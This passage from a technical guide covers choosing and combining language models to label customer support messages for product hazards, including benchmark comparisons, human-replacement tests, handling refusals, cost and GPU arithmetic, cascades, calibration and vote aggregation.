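| gpt-5.5 | API | 0.660 | 0.775 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Local | 0.648 | 0.770 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | API | 0.647 | 0.772 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Local | 0.639 | 0.762 |
| gpt-5.4-nano | API | 0.632 | 0.748 |
| Mistral Small 24B | Local | 0.629 | 0.740 |
| Qwen3 14B | Local | 0.608 | 0.749 |
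| Qwen3 30B-A3B | Local | 0.593 | 0.744 |

The best API model for each task beat the best local model by 0.015 F1 on average, but a local model matched or beat it on 9 of the 34 tasks. Performance varied a lot between tasks. Mistral Small, seventh overall, came first on three, including finding populist sentences in Italian manifestos. Its accuracy on that task was 90% but its F1 was only 0.455, so even the best model was poor at identifying the rare populist sentences.

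The API models' advantage grew as the labelling scheme became more difficult. On simple tasks, with short instructions and only one or two labels actually used, the best API model scored 0.740 and the best local model 0.735. On tasks with at least eight labels actually used, or several answers per item, the scores were 0.605 and 0.555. The support-message job looks like one of the simple tasks because it needs only a single yes or no, although none of the 34 tasks involved product safety.

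Hilbig picked the best model for each task after seeing the results, which inflates the scores of both groups and slightly favours the local one, because it had five candidates to the other's four. But the local models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, while OpenAI's ran with it at a medium setting, which favours OpenAI's. Many of the items also came from public datasets that any of the models might have seen in training. Even with these caveats, a gap of 0.015 does not look large, and it supports the sensible advice to label 100 to 300 cases and then test a cheap API model, a flagship one and at least two local ones.

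McLaren and colleagues tested six open-weight models, with between 20 and 72 billion parameters, under identical conditions on four political tasks. A different model had the highest F1 score on each task. Larger models were not reliably better. When rating how far speakers approved of EU proposals, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 was right 45% of the time and the 27-billion-parameter version 41%. Adding worked examples to the prompt, telling the model it was an expert, or asking it to reason step by step helped some models and harmed others.

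The finding about models holds when accuracy replaces F1, although one model then leads on two of the tasks. The evidence about prompts is weaker than it looks, because some large changes in F1 may come from how answers were scored. When the researchers asked DeepSeek R1 to reason step by step about whether economic news was positive or negative, its F1 fell from 0.71 to 0.47. Its accuracy barely moved, from 72.9% to 71.9%, so an answer outside the two permitted labels is a more likely cause than the researchers' suggestion that the model may have second-guessed correct judgements. A scoring program that treats such an answer as a third label, with an F1 of zero, would lower an average of 0.71 to exactly 0.47. Worked examples likewise appeared to raise DeepSeek R1's F1 from 0.39 to 0.68 on sentences about environmental damage, while its accuracy fell from 94.8% to 93.7%. Some changes are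 not artefacts of this kind, since telling Llama 3.1 that it was an expert cut its accuracy on those sentences from 79% to 71%.

They recommend shortlisting models that the project can afford to run, comparing them using a plain prompt, and trying worked examples or other prompt styles only if the best model isn't good enough. This order is sound however much prompts matter, because it involves the fewest comparisons and so gives luck the least chance to affect which option scores best.

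### Finding an open-weight backup

A company that chooses a hosted model may want a replacement ready in case the provider retires it. Cheng and colleagues designed their method, called SILICON, partly for this. After settling the definitions, the reference labels and the prompt, they run the chosen hosted model and several open-weight ones on the same items. For each pairing of a model with an item they record 1 if the label matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't, and fit a logistic regression:

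logit P(match) = α₀ + α₁·[model 1] + α₂·[model 2] + …

The chosen model is the baseline, and each bracket is 1 for answers from its model and 0 otherwise. A negative α means the model matches the reference less often than the baseline does. Because every model labels the same items, the researchers group errors by item when calculating uncertainty, so an item that is hard for every model doesn't count as several independent failures. If the 95% interval for an open-weight model's α includes zero, the model qualifies as a backup.

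Every task on which a closed model came first had at least one qualifying open-weight model. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the backups were as good. An interval that includes zero means only that the data failed to reveal a difference, and the smaller the reference set, the more differences it fails to reveal. Theirs had between 109 and 200 items. If two models differ in correctness on a fifth of 109 items, the margin on the gap between them is about 8 points either way. In the chat-intent task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a kappa of 0.43 and the best open-weight model 0.25, yet at least one open-weight model still qualified. (The regression counts only exact matches, which were harder to achieve on this task because a turn could have several intents.)

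A company that needs a backup *as good as* its chosen model should require evidence that the backup is good enough, using a *non-inferiority test*. It first decides how much worse the backup may be, say 3 points, and accepts it only if the whole confidence interval for the backup's shortfall stays below that limit. In the 18-to-12 example, the interval for B's shortfall runs from about −2 to +6 points, so B fails this test even though it passes the SILICON test. With 1,000 messages and two equally good models that differ on a tenth of them, the margin of error shrinks to about 2 points, and the backup has a fair chance of passing.

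Two equally accurate models can still produce different labels. With yes-or-no labels, if one model is right and the other wrong on 30 of 300 messages, they disagree on those 30 labels. At that rate, changing models would change about 10,000 labels over the full job, even if the number of errors stayed the same.

### Testing whether a model can replace a person

An accuracy of 85% may be excellent if a second careful person would match the reference labels only 80% of the time. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a test based on this idea. The test requires at least three people to label the same 50 to 100 items.

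Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe label 100 messages. The test sets Ana's labels aside and checks, for each message, whether the model or Ana agrees more closely with Ben and Chloe. Ties count for both. If the model does better on 10 messages, Ana does better on 8, and they tie on 82, the model is at least as good as Ana on 92% of messages (ρ_f), and Ana is at least as good as the model on 90% (ρ_h). The model beats Ana if ρ_f is significantly greater than ρ_h − ε, where ε is an allowance for the higher cost of human annotators. The test repeats this comparison for Ben and Chloe, with a correction for running several tests, and the model passes if it beats at least half of the people. To compare models with one another, the researchers average ρ_f over the annotators.

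The result depends largely on the allowance, ε. The model clearly beats Ana when ε = 0.1, but its 2-point lead is far too small to be significant when ε = 0.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with at least one of four prompting techniques. Hosted models such as GPT-4o did better than the open-weight models of the time. Because any combination of model and prompt could produce a pass, the nine-of-ten result is weaker evidence for any particular model than it sounds.

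The basic test can also pass a model that misses every instance of a rare label. Suppose only 3 of the 100 messages report hazards and all three people agree on every label. A model that never reports a hazard ties with each person on 97 messages and loses on 3. Its ρ_f is 0.97, well above 1 − 0.1, so it passes. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for unbalanced labels, which the hazard job would need.

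*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a successor that doesn't require the same people to label every item. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each (in the usual setting), and replaces one of the three with the model's label. The model passes if agreement within the mixed groups is not meaningfully lower than within the all-human groups. By default, disagreement may grow by at most a tenth. The model that never reports a hazard fails this test because the test uses a chance-corrected measure and ties its allowance to how much the people disagree. In that example the people never disagree, so the allowance is zero.

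The results were also less encouraging, with 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings passing, or 95 when each model used its best prompt. About 100 items were often enough.

Passing either test shows that a model is about as good as another person from the same pool. If the people in the pool are careless, a model can pass and still label poorly. Omar and colleagues advise against using their test when human agreement is below 0.2. A model that fails may still be useful, because a company training a classifier can sometimes accept labels a little worse than a person's if it can afford many more of them.

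### Refusals and malformed answers

Sometimes a model returns no usable label. It may refuse to discuss the message, write a paragraph instead of a yes or no, or invent a category such as "possibly". In Hilbig's benchmark, this happened in only 95 of 147,825 answers when each prompt contained one item. Putting ten items in one prompt saves time and changed F1 very little on average, but for some combinations of model and task it left most items without a usable label. Gemma 4 26B gave unusable answers for 72% of items when sorting Mexican freedom-of-information requests by topic, and Qwen3 30B-A3B did so for 51% when classifying protests. In a separate trial, the hosted model gpt-5.5 failed on 68% of items in a protest task. A project should therefore test its prompts in exactly the form it will use for the full job.

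The usual way to score a model is to drop the unusable answers and calculate accuracy on the rest, as Hilbig did. This is harmless when failures are rare or random, but they may well be concentrated in certain kinds of messages. A message about a burned child or a threat to set fire to a shop is more likely to trigger a refusal than one about a late refund, and a long, angry account of an accident is more likely to result in an answer in the wrong format. Suppose the model returns no label for 2,000 of the 100,000 messages, and 1,500 of those are among the 10,000 hazards. Only 2% of the labels are missing, but the training set has lost 15% of its hazards and under 1% of the other messages. The missing hazards may also be the most serious.

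The company can detect this with the reference set by counting failures separately for messages that people labelled "hazard" and "no hazard". It should calculate each score twice, once without the failures and once with them counted as errors. If the two scores differ much, the model isn't ready for the full job.

Trying again or specifying a clearer format fixes many failures. Some hosted services can also restrict a model's output to the permitted labels. This prevents malformed answers but may turn a refusal into a guess that looks like any other label, so the company should check accuracy on messages the model would otherwise refuse. Adding a permitted answer such as "cannot tell" gives the model an alternative to guessing. The company should send messages that still have no label to another model or a person. Labeling them "no hazard", the most common label, would teach the classifier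 to ignore the messages it is meant to find.

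## Calculating cost and time

Once several models agree well enough with the human labels, the company can compare them on price and speed. The arithmetic is simple, but it depends on the number of output tokens and the speed of a rented GPU, and people can easily misjudge either by a factor of ten.

### The two formulas

For a hosted model,

API cost = (1 − d) × (N × input price + C × cached-input price + O × output price),

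where N is the number of fresh input tokens, C the number of repeated input tokens that the provider has already processed and stored, and O the number of output tokens, all in millions. Prices are per million tokens, and d is the discount for batch processing. Apart from the discount, this is the formula OpenAI gives customers for its token charges.

Customers get the batch discount by submitting their requests together and letting the provider run them when it has spare capacity. OpenAI takes 50% off the price of input and output for work it can spread over 24 hours, and Anthropic has offered the same discount. Nobody is waiting for an individual label, so there is rarely a reason to pay full price for labelling.

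For an open-weight model on a rented machine,

local cost = GPU-hours × hourly rate + set-up hours × hourly wage.

GPU-hours are the number of tokens divided by the number the GPU can process in an hour. Set-up time covers installing the serving software, downloading the weights and fixing out-of-memory errors. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026), which prices a similar labelling scheme, warns against hiding the costs of training and supervision in a per-label rate.

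### Why output costs more than input

A model can read a whole prompt in parallel because all the tokens are already there, but it has to write one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the GPU has to fetch the model's weights from memory, which is about 16 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters at 16-bit precision.

*Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (Patil, 2026) reports how long an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took to read and write tokens on a lightly loaded H100. The model took 38 milliseconds to read a 512-token prompt and begin its answer, then about 7 milliseconds for each further token. Writing a token therefore took more than 90 times as long as reading one. The gap narrows when a GPU handles many requests together, because each time it loads the model's weights from memory it can use them for all the requests. OpenAI and Anthropic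 charge about five times as much for output as for input on their current flagship models.

Customers also pay for the reasoning a model writes before its answer, even if the provider hides it. Google Cloud lists a single output price for "response and reasoning". Some flagship models may not let customers switch reasoning off. For example, the reasoning settings in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation run from low to maximum. Reasoning can easily raise a job's output from a budgeted 20 tokens per message to several hundred.

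Hidden reasoning made up most of the bill in a job about the size of the support-message one. Morin and Marttinen Larsson (2026), in *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation*, paid about $104 for GPT-5 to make 143,933 grammatical judgements about passages containing the verb "consider". Their token counts and GPT-5's prices imply that output made up about 90% of the bill, at roughly 65 tokens per judgement. The prompt allowed only a number and a label for each passage, which take about five tokens, so nearly all the other output must have been hidden reasoning. Without it, the job would have cost around $17.

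About 99% of the labels were correct in a sample the researchers checked, so the reasoning may have been worth the money. A project can test whether reasoning is worth paying for by running its reference set at different reasoning settings and comparing accuracy. The same trial gives the number of billed tokens per message, which the project can use to estimate its budget.

### The support-message job at late-2026 prices

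The job has 60 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list had GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, so the job would cost 60 × $0.10 + 2 × $0.50 = $7, or $3.50 at batch prices. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI added to the list later that month, costs $8 and $40 per million, so the job would cost $560, or $280 at batch prices. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* has the same standard prices as Astra.

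The cost of a rented GPU has to be estimated from how long the job would take. At the reading speed Patil measured, an H100 running the 8-billion-parameter model would read 60 million tokens in 1.2 hours. At full load, it generated 6,238 tokens per second, so the 2 million output tokens would take about five more minutes. A 32-billion-parameter model does about four times as much arithmetic per token, so the same job would probably take about five hours. The table assumes a rent of $2.50 an hour.

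| Option | Time | Cost | Cost with 300 reasoning tokens per message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Luna, batch | Up to 24 hours | $3.50 | $11 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (mid-priced), batch | Up to 24 hours | $70 | $220 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, batch | Up to 24 hours | $280 | $880 |
| 8B model, rented H100 | 1.3 hours | $3.25 | $6.60 |
| 32B model, rented H100 | 5 hours | $13 | $27 |

GPU rental prices vary a good deal. Patil used Microsoft's list price of $6.98 per H100-hour, while *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* found older, slower cards for $0.59 an hour in October 2026. The figures for local models also leave out set-up.

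Suppose setting up the local model takes one working day more than setting up the API, at a cost of $400. The break-even volume, above which the local model is cheaper, is

V = extra set-up cost / (API cost per message − local cost per message).

Compared with Astra in batch, the 32-billion-parameter model saves $267 per 100,000 messages, so the company recovers its $400 after about 150,000 messages. The 8-billion-parameter model saves only 25 cents per 100,000 messages compared with Luna in batch, so the company would need to label 160 million messages to break even. The 32-billion-parameter model costs more to run than Luna, so it never breaks even against Luna. For a single job of this size, a hosted model is cheaper. If the company expects to label a second batch, renting a GPU can cost less than using the flagship model, provided the local model did about as well on the reference set.

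Caching could lower the hosted prices further. If 400 of the 600 input tokens in each request are the same labelling instructions, and OpenAI charges the cached price for all 400, the Astra batch job drops from $280 to about $128, plus a small fee for storing the instructions. But providers have usually cached only repeated passages of about a thousand tokens or more, so instructions this short may not qualify.

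As an alternative to batch jobs, OpenAI takes 40% off the standard price of some models if it has eight hours to finish, and 30% off if it has two. At the standard price, the time depends mostly on how many requests the customer sends at once. Morin and Marttinen Larsson sent their requests one after another, each with 100 passages, and waited 58.6 hours. Sending ten requests at a time would have taken about six hours and cost the same, while a batch job would have cut the bill to about $52.

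Human labelling costs more than most of these options. At an assumed $25 an hour, the 34 hours of labelling for the reference set would cost $850. Having people label everything would cost far more. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), online workers labelled 5,000 TikTok comments for $416, while GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 in batch for $28. At those rates, 100,000 labels would cost about $8,300 from people and about $108 from the model.

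Repeated runs can use up some of these savings. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) puts the cost of classifying 170,623 items with three hosted models at $147.59, and notes that each extra model adds to the total. This is another reason to choose the prompt and model on the reference set, where even a flagship model is affordable. Hilbig's whole benchmark of 16,425 labels cost about $4 with gpt-5.4-nano and would have cost about $71 with gpt-5.5.

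### Keeping a rented GPU full

A GPU costs the same per hour whether it is busy or idle, so the price per token depends on how much work it gets:

cost per million output tokens = hourly rate × 1,000,000 / (3,600 × output tokens per second).

Patil ran Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model, on a pair of H100s that cost $13.96 an hour together. When one request arrived per second, the pair wrote about 254 tokens per second, at $15.25 per million. With 25 requests per second, it wrote about 4,450, and the price fell to $0.87. For the 8-billion-parameter model on a single H100, the price fell from $7.60 to $0.37 between the same two loads, and to $0.31 with the GPU full. (These prices already include the time spent reading prompts.)

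*Utilisation* is the tokens a GPU produces as a share of the most it could produce. Patil found that most public cost calculators either ask the user to guess it or assume 100%. The standard Nvidia monitoring tool reports a different figure, the share of time in which the GPU is running anything at all, which can be high even when only one request is in progress.

The operator of a live service, such as a chatbot, can't choose when customers write and has to answer them quickly. At the loads where Patil's costs were lowest, the first word took at least 2.5 seconds to arrive for half of the requests, and more than 5 seconds for the slowest 1%. With a reasonable limit on delays, the lowest possible cost was 13% to 91% higher, depending on the model. The operator also pays for the hours at night when hardly anyone writes.

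The support-message job avoids both problems because all 100,000 messages are ready at the start and it doesn't matter whether a particular label takes a tenth of a second or a minute. The company can keep hundreds of requests in progress until the messages run out, then stop renting the GPU. Patil's figures for a full GPU therefore apply, and the $15.25 figure is mostly irrelevant.

If the labelling script waited for each answer before sending the next message, the 8-billion-parameter model would take about 0.18 seconds per message, and the job would take five hours instead of 1.3. If the model also wrote 300 reasoning tokens per message, the job would take about 63 hours instead of less than three. Serving programs such as vLLM, which Patil used, combine requests automatically, but only if the script submits many at once.

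### Renting by the month or buying

*Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (Olympio, Servera Bondroit and colleagues, 2026) calculates when renting a GPU continuously becomes cheaper than using an API. It uses a price of $3.07 an hour, or $2,241 a month, for an A100, an older data-centre GPU. The GPU would have to process 3.7 billion tokens a month to break even with an API that charges $0.60 per million tokens, or 14.9 billion with one that charges $0.15. The paper puts the capacity of one GPU at 288 million tokens a month and concludes that token prices alone don't justify renting one continuously.

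That capacity, about 110 tokens per second, looks much too low. In their own speed tests, 200 simultaneous users each received 21 to 26 tokens per second, more than 4,000 in total. The sustained figure would be lower because users spend some of their time waiting. Still, the easier break-even point requires only about 1,400 tokens per second, which a full A100 could plausibly sustain with models of this size. The harder one requires about 5,700, which is probably more than it could sustain.

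Their advice is right for most labelling projects anyway, because few process billions of tokens a month. One month's rent would pay to run the whole support-message job on GPT-6 Luna 320 times, even without the batch discount. The company should rent by the hour and stop when the job is done.

Some studies are more favorable to buying hardware. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a $2,000 consumer GPU running a model of about 30 billion parameters would pay for itself within three months, but that clusters for the largest open models could take more than five years. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (Knoop and Holtmann, 2026) estimates that running small and medium models on consumer GPUs costs 2 to 9 cents per million tokens, including the hardware, and that the cards would pay for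 themselves in under four months.

Both estimates depend on steady use. Knoop and Holtmann assume 30 million tokens a day, equivalent to a new support-message job every two days. Pan and colleagues assume that the machine runs at full capacity for 160 hours a month, an assumption that Patil criticises. They also count two thirds of the tokens as output, compared with about 3% in the support-message job, so their formula overstates what an API would charge for labelling. Neither calculation includes staff time.

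*Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026) includes the one-time cost of building a local system to label radiology reports, spread over three years. But its local price per report assumes a GPU that runs 4,000 hours a year and processes 4,500 reports an hour. That is 18 million reports a year, far more than an ordinary hospital produces.

Falling API prices make buying a GPU riskier. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80% on July 30, three weeks after its launch, while cheap Chinese open-weight models were pressuring American developers. The support-message job would have cost about $72 on that model before the cut and $14.40 after it. By November it cost $7 on GPT-6 Luna. Flagship prices fell more slowly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra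 API Rates* (2026) dates the latest reduction to November 17, when the cost of the same job fell from $700 to $560. A company that bought a GPU in early July to avoid Luna's old price would have lost most of the expected saving within the month.

### Model size and large volumes of text

When a model writes long texts instead of labels, its size greatly affects the price. Niklaus and colleagues collected the H100 time used to generate four synthetic datasets. The last column below again assumes that an H100 costs $2.50 an hour.

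| Dataset | Model that wrote it | Tokens per GPU-hour | Cost per million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FinePhrase | SmolLM2, 1.7B | About 33 million | $0.08 |
| SYNTH | Fine-tuned models | 20 million | $0.13 |
| Cosmopedia | Mixtral 8x7B | Under 2.5 million | Over $1.00 |
| REWIRE | Llama 3.3, 70B | About 1.1 million | $2.27 |

The comparison is slightly unfair to the larger models, because FinePhrase used *speculative decoding*, in which software predicts several tokens ahead and the model checks them together, while the other projects may have used slower software. But the 70-billion-parameter model has about 40 times as many weights as the smallest one, so a thirtyfold difference in speed isn't surprising.

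These figures are mainly useful for jobs that produce a lot of text. Applying them to all 62 million tokens of the support-message job would give 56 hours for the 70-billion-parameter model, which is too high because nearly all of those tokens are input.

Local generation was cheaper for FinePhrase. Its 486 billion tokens took about 14,700 GPU-hours, or $37,000 at the assumed rent. Generating the same amount of output with GPT-6 Luna in batch would cost about $121,000, before any charge for input. Set-up labour hardly matters at that scale. Running the 70-billion-parameter model locally, however, costs $2.27 per million tokens, several times as much as Luna. A project might still choose it because its licence permits uses that OpenAI's terms forbid.

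### Two projects that point in opposite directions

Donhauser and colleagues had the open-weight Gemma 3 27B label each sentence of German restaurant reviews five times, with 30 worked examples in the prompt, and kept the labels that most runs produced. They estimated a cost of about $0.0025 per sentence on their own hardware, compared with $0.36 on GPT-5.2 Pro and £0.41 for crowd workers.

The costs given for the two models differ by more than a hundredfold, but neither figure comes from an actual bill. The API estimate multiplies about 10,000 tokens per sentence by the list price of a premium model. On GPT-6 Luna, 10,000 tokens cost between $0.001 and $0.005, depending on how many are output. Long prompts with short answers cost close to the lower figure, so a cheap hosted model would now probably cost less than the self-hosted one. Most of the difference in the original comparison came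 from choosing an expensive API.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts*, got the opposite result. They asked models to find 17 story elements, such as a character's goal or the outcome of an attempt, in 64 spoken stories. DeepSeek-R1, used through an API, took 30 minutes and cost ¥0.66. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 took 38 hours on a rented GPU and cost ¥50.61. It also agreed less with the human annotators, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.53 compared with R1's 0.79. (The two humans reached 0.87 with each other.)

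The local model produced 635,726 tokens in 38 hours, fewer than five per second. Patil's H100 generated about 255 per second when it was nearly idle, though with a smaller model. The Mandarin project therefore got very little output for its GPU rent, perhaps because it processed the stories one at a time or because the model didn't fit in the GPU's memory. A suitable GPU should reach 500 tokens per second by processing many stories together. At that speed, the job would have taken 21 minutes and cost about ¥0.47, slightly less than R1. Better software would not have improved the labels, though, and a kappa of 0.53 is a good reason to reject the local model regardless of cost.

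Zhao and colleagues then used R1 to label all 414 stories in their collection, which took about three hours and cost less than ¥5. People spent another 21 hours checking its labels, compared with an estimated 69 hours to label the stories by hand.

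## Dividing the work among several models

The company with 100,000 support messages can divide the labeling among several models. In a *cascade*, a cheap local model labels every message, and software sends those with uncertain labels to a stronger model over an API. In a *vote*, several models label every message and a rule combines their answers. In a *split by role*, which suits written answers better than yes-or-no labels, one model writes, another filters and a third judges. A cascade mainly saves money, while a vote costs more but may reduce errors.

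### How a cascade works

The local model gives each message a label and a confidence score. If the score is above a threshold, the label stands. Otherwise the message goes to the API model, whose label replaces the local one.

Suppose the local model is confident about 85,000 messages and labels 91% of them correctly, but labels only 58% of the other 15,000 correctly. Its accuracy alone would be 0.85 × 0.91 + 0.15 × 0.58 = 86%. Sending those 15,000 messages to an API model that gets 80% of them right raises accuracy to 0.85 × 0.91 + 0.15 × 0.80 = 89%, for 15% of the full API cost. With GPT-6.2 Astra in batch mode, the company pays $42 instead of $280, plus $13 to run a 32-billion-parameter local model.

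That saves $225, but setting up the local model takes $400 of staff time. For one job of this size, the company could use the cheap hosted model GPT-6 Luna as the first stage and pay about $46 in total. A local first stage makes more sense if more batches are coming, or if the company wants to keep most messages on its own machines. Even then, 15,000 messages go to a provider, and they may well include the longest and most personal ones.

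The improvement in accuracy is the share of messages passed on, multiplied by how much more accurate the API model is on them: 0.15 × (0.80 − 0.58) = 0.033, or 3.3 percentage points. If the API model is right on 91% of all messages and the local model on 86%, passing on a random 15% would gain only 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.0075, or 0.75 points. Most of the benefit therefore comes from choosing the right messages to pass on.

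A cascade also can't correct a label that the local model got wrong with high confidence. About 10,650 labels are still wrong at the end, and 7,650 of them are on messages that the local model kept.

### Getting a useful confidence score

With an open-weight model, the company can read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and use the gap between them as the score. Hosted models often don't allow this. Burleigh (2026) notes in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* that Anthropic's API doesn't expose token probabilities and that OpenAI disables them for reasoning models such as GPT-5.4. Asking the same question ten times and counting the answers would also give a score, but it would multiply the bill, so the remaining option is to ask the model how sure it is.

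Burleigh, who works at the education nonprofit Khan Academy, tested this on 2,100 decisions about whether a student had shown understanding of a maths problem in a conversation with a chatbot. Three small hosted models each gave a judgement, a justification and then a probability from 0 to 100 that the judgement was correct. Burleigh used a statistic called AUROC to measure how well the probabilities separated correct judgements from wrong ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct judgement has a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

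Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.857, GPT-5.4 nano 0.757 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.678. Flash-Lite gave only three different values, nearly all close to 100. A cascade that started with Flash-Lite could not match the accuracy of the large Gemini model behind it at any threshold.

The best cascade passed Haiku's uncertain decisions to Claude Opus 4.6. It reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.802 and cost 76% less than Opus alone, which reached 0.819. That is good value, but Haiku alone had already reached 0.783, so the cascade closed only about half of a small gap. Haiku alone also scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 (0.770), the large model in one of the other pairs. A project should therefore look for a better first model before adding a second.

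Haiku's average confidence was 91% on decisions where all three human annotators agreed and 83% where they split. This suggests that the scores reflect real difficulty. A stronger model can add only so much, however, because careful people would disagree about how to label some of the messages a cascade passes to it.

### Setting the threshold

To set the threshold, the company runs both models on the same human-labelled messages. It can then calculate the cascade's accuracy and cost at every possible threshold without further API calls. Burleigh discarded any threshold that another matched or beat on both measures, then chose the cheapest one that kept kappa within 0.02 of the large model's. The chosen threshold may have done well partly by luck, so the company should measure the final accuracy on messages it didn't use to choose the threshold.

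*HyPAC* (2026) describes a more cautious method for cascades that pass difficult items to a human expert. For each threshold, it calculates an upper limit that the true error rate is unlikely to exceed, and it keeps as many items with the model as it can while that limit stays below a chosen tolerance. Suppose the company tests its cascade on 550 messages, and the local model keeps 85% of them and labels 42 of those wrongly. The observed error is 7.6% of all messages, but a 95% upper limit is about 9.5%. If the company tolerates 8%, it would have to pass on more messages, even though the observed error is below 8%.

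That calculation assumes the expert makes no mistakes. If the expert is an API model that is wrong on 20% of the difficult messages, the error rate rises by another 3 percentage points.

### Why confidence needs calibration

A model that reports 90% confidence should be right nine times out of ten, but often isn't. *Calibration* corrects this with labelled data. In a simple version, the company groups its reference messages by reported confidence, measures the accuracy in each group, and uses that accuracy in place of the reported confidence. Isotonic regression, a common method, fits a curve that never falls, so higher reported confidence never leads to lower corrected confidence.

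This kind of curve barely changes the order of the messages, so it can't fix a model whose scores don't separate correct labels from incorrect ones. Burleigh's way of choosing a threshold uses only the order, so it doesn't need calibration. Calibration is useful when the company wants to read a threshold as an expected error rate or compare scores across labels or models.

Comparing across labels matters a great deal for rare hazards. In the earlier reference test, only 21 of the model's 57 hazard labels were right, compared with 234 of its 243 "no hazard" labels. If the model reported 90% confidence for every label, a single threshold would treat them all alike. Calibrating the two labels separately would show that the hazard labels should be checked. Passing on all 57, which are 19% of the messages, would include 36 of the model's 45 errors. The other nine errors are missed hazards, which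 the company cares about most, so it also needs a strict threshold for accepting "no hazard".

*Scaling Dense Retrieval with LLM-Annotated Training Data* (2026) describes a cascade that rated how well products matched shoppers' searches. It used three fine-tuned classifiers, with 184 million, 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, and passed a search-product pair to the next size up whenever confidence was too low. The paper reports that calibrating each label separately worked best. *UCCI* (2026) describes a cascade for picking out names and similar items in 75,000 real queries. It cut costs by 31% compared with running the large model on everything, with an F1 of 0.91, and calibrating the scores mattered more than refining the threshold. The saving is much smaller than Burleigh's 76%, so a project can't assume a typical figure.

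*When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) found that calibration fitted on one part of a dataset carried over to the rest. Calibration may not carry over to next year's messages, though. If the company launches a new product and customers describe its faults in new ways, the company should label a fresh sample and calibrate again.

### What a vote gains, and when it loses

If three annotators are each right on 80% of messages and their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three or exactly two are right, which happens 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. If the three are instead always right or wrong together on half of the messages, the vote is no better than one annotator on that half. Overall accuracy is then 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 89.6% = 84.8%, so the company gets half the gain for the same cost of running three models.

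Adding more annotators of this kind soon stops helping. Even an unlimited number would only bring the vote up to 90%. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derive a similar limit for models that all have the same accuracy α and the same correlation ρ between their underlying tendencies to err. However many models vote, the error rate can't fall below

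Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are 80% accurate with a correlation of 0.5, the limit is about 12%.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best model in it, even when the models' errors are independent. If one model is right 90% of the time and two are right 70% of the time, the majority is right on only 86.8% of messages, because the two weaker models sometimes outvote the better one. The best rule for independent annotators with known accuracies weights each one's vote by log(p / (1 − p)), where p is its accuracy. Here the strong model's weight is 2.20 and each weak one's is 0.85, so the two weak models can never outvote it, and the company might as well use the strong model alone.

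### Dawid–Skene aggregation

The company can calculate those weights from a reference set. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for cases where nobody knows the right answers. It estimates the labels and each annotator's reliability together:

1. Take the majority vote as a provisional label for each message.
2. For each annotator, count how often it answered "hazard" when the provisional label was "hazard", and how often when it was "no hazard".
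3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each message reports a hazard.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the probabilities stop changing.

The third step uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a message reports a hazard. It multiplies the overall share of messages that report hazards by each annotator's probability of giving the answer it gave if the message does report one. It does the same for no hazard, then scales the two results to add up to 1.

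Suppose 10% of messages report hazards. Model A finds 90% of them and raises false alarms on 5% of other messages, while models B and C each find 60% and raise false alarms on 20%. If B and C answer "hazard" and A answers "no", a majority vote gives "hazard". The Dawid–Skene calculation gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0036 for a hazard and 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0342 for no hazard, so the probability of a hazard is about 10%.

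The multiplication is valid only if the annotators' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. If five of the annotators are the same model under different names, with B's error rates, and all answer "hazard", the first answer raises the probability of a hazard from 10% to 25%. The other four add no information, but Dawid–Skene counts all five and arrives at 96%. In practice the result could be even worse, because the method estimates reliability from agreement, and five copies always agree.

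Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, show that realistic dependence can have similar effects. In one example with three annotators, a method that assumes independence picks the wrong label with near-certainty, even though it uses each annotator's true accuracy. They also prove that such a method can keep making a constant share of errors however many annotators are added, even when every annotator is better than chance.

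Their alternative adds a number for each pair of models that describes how strongly the two tend to vote together. If those tendencies are the same for hazards and other messages, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that discount repeated evidence. If they differ, the pattern of agreement is a clue to the label that a weighted vote can't use. With six language models as judges, the method beat the classical ones on three real tasks, but it has more quantities to estimate, so it is less attractive for a small job.

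### How often models make the same mistakes

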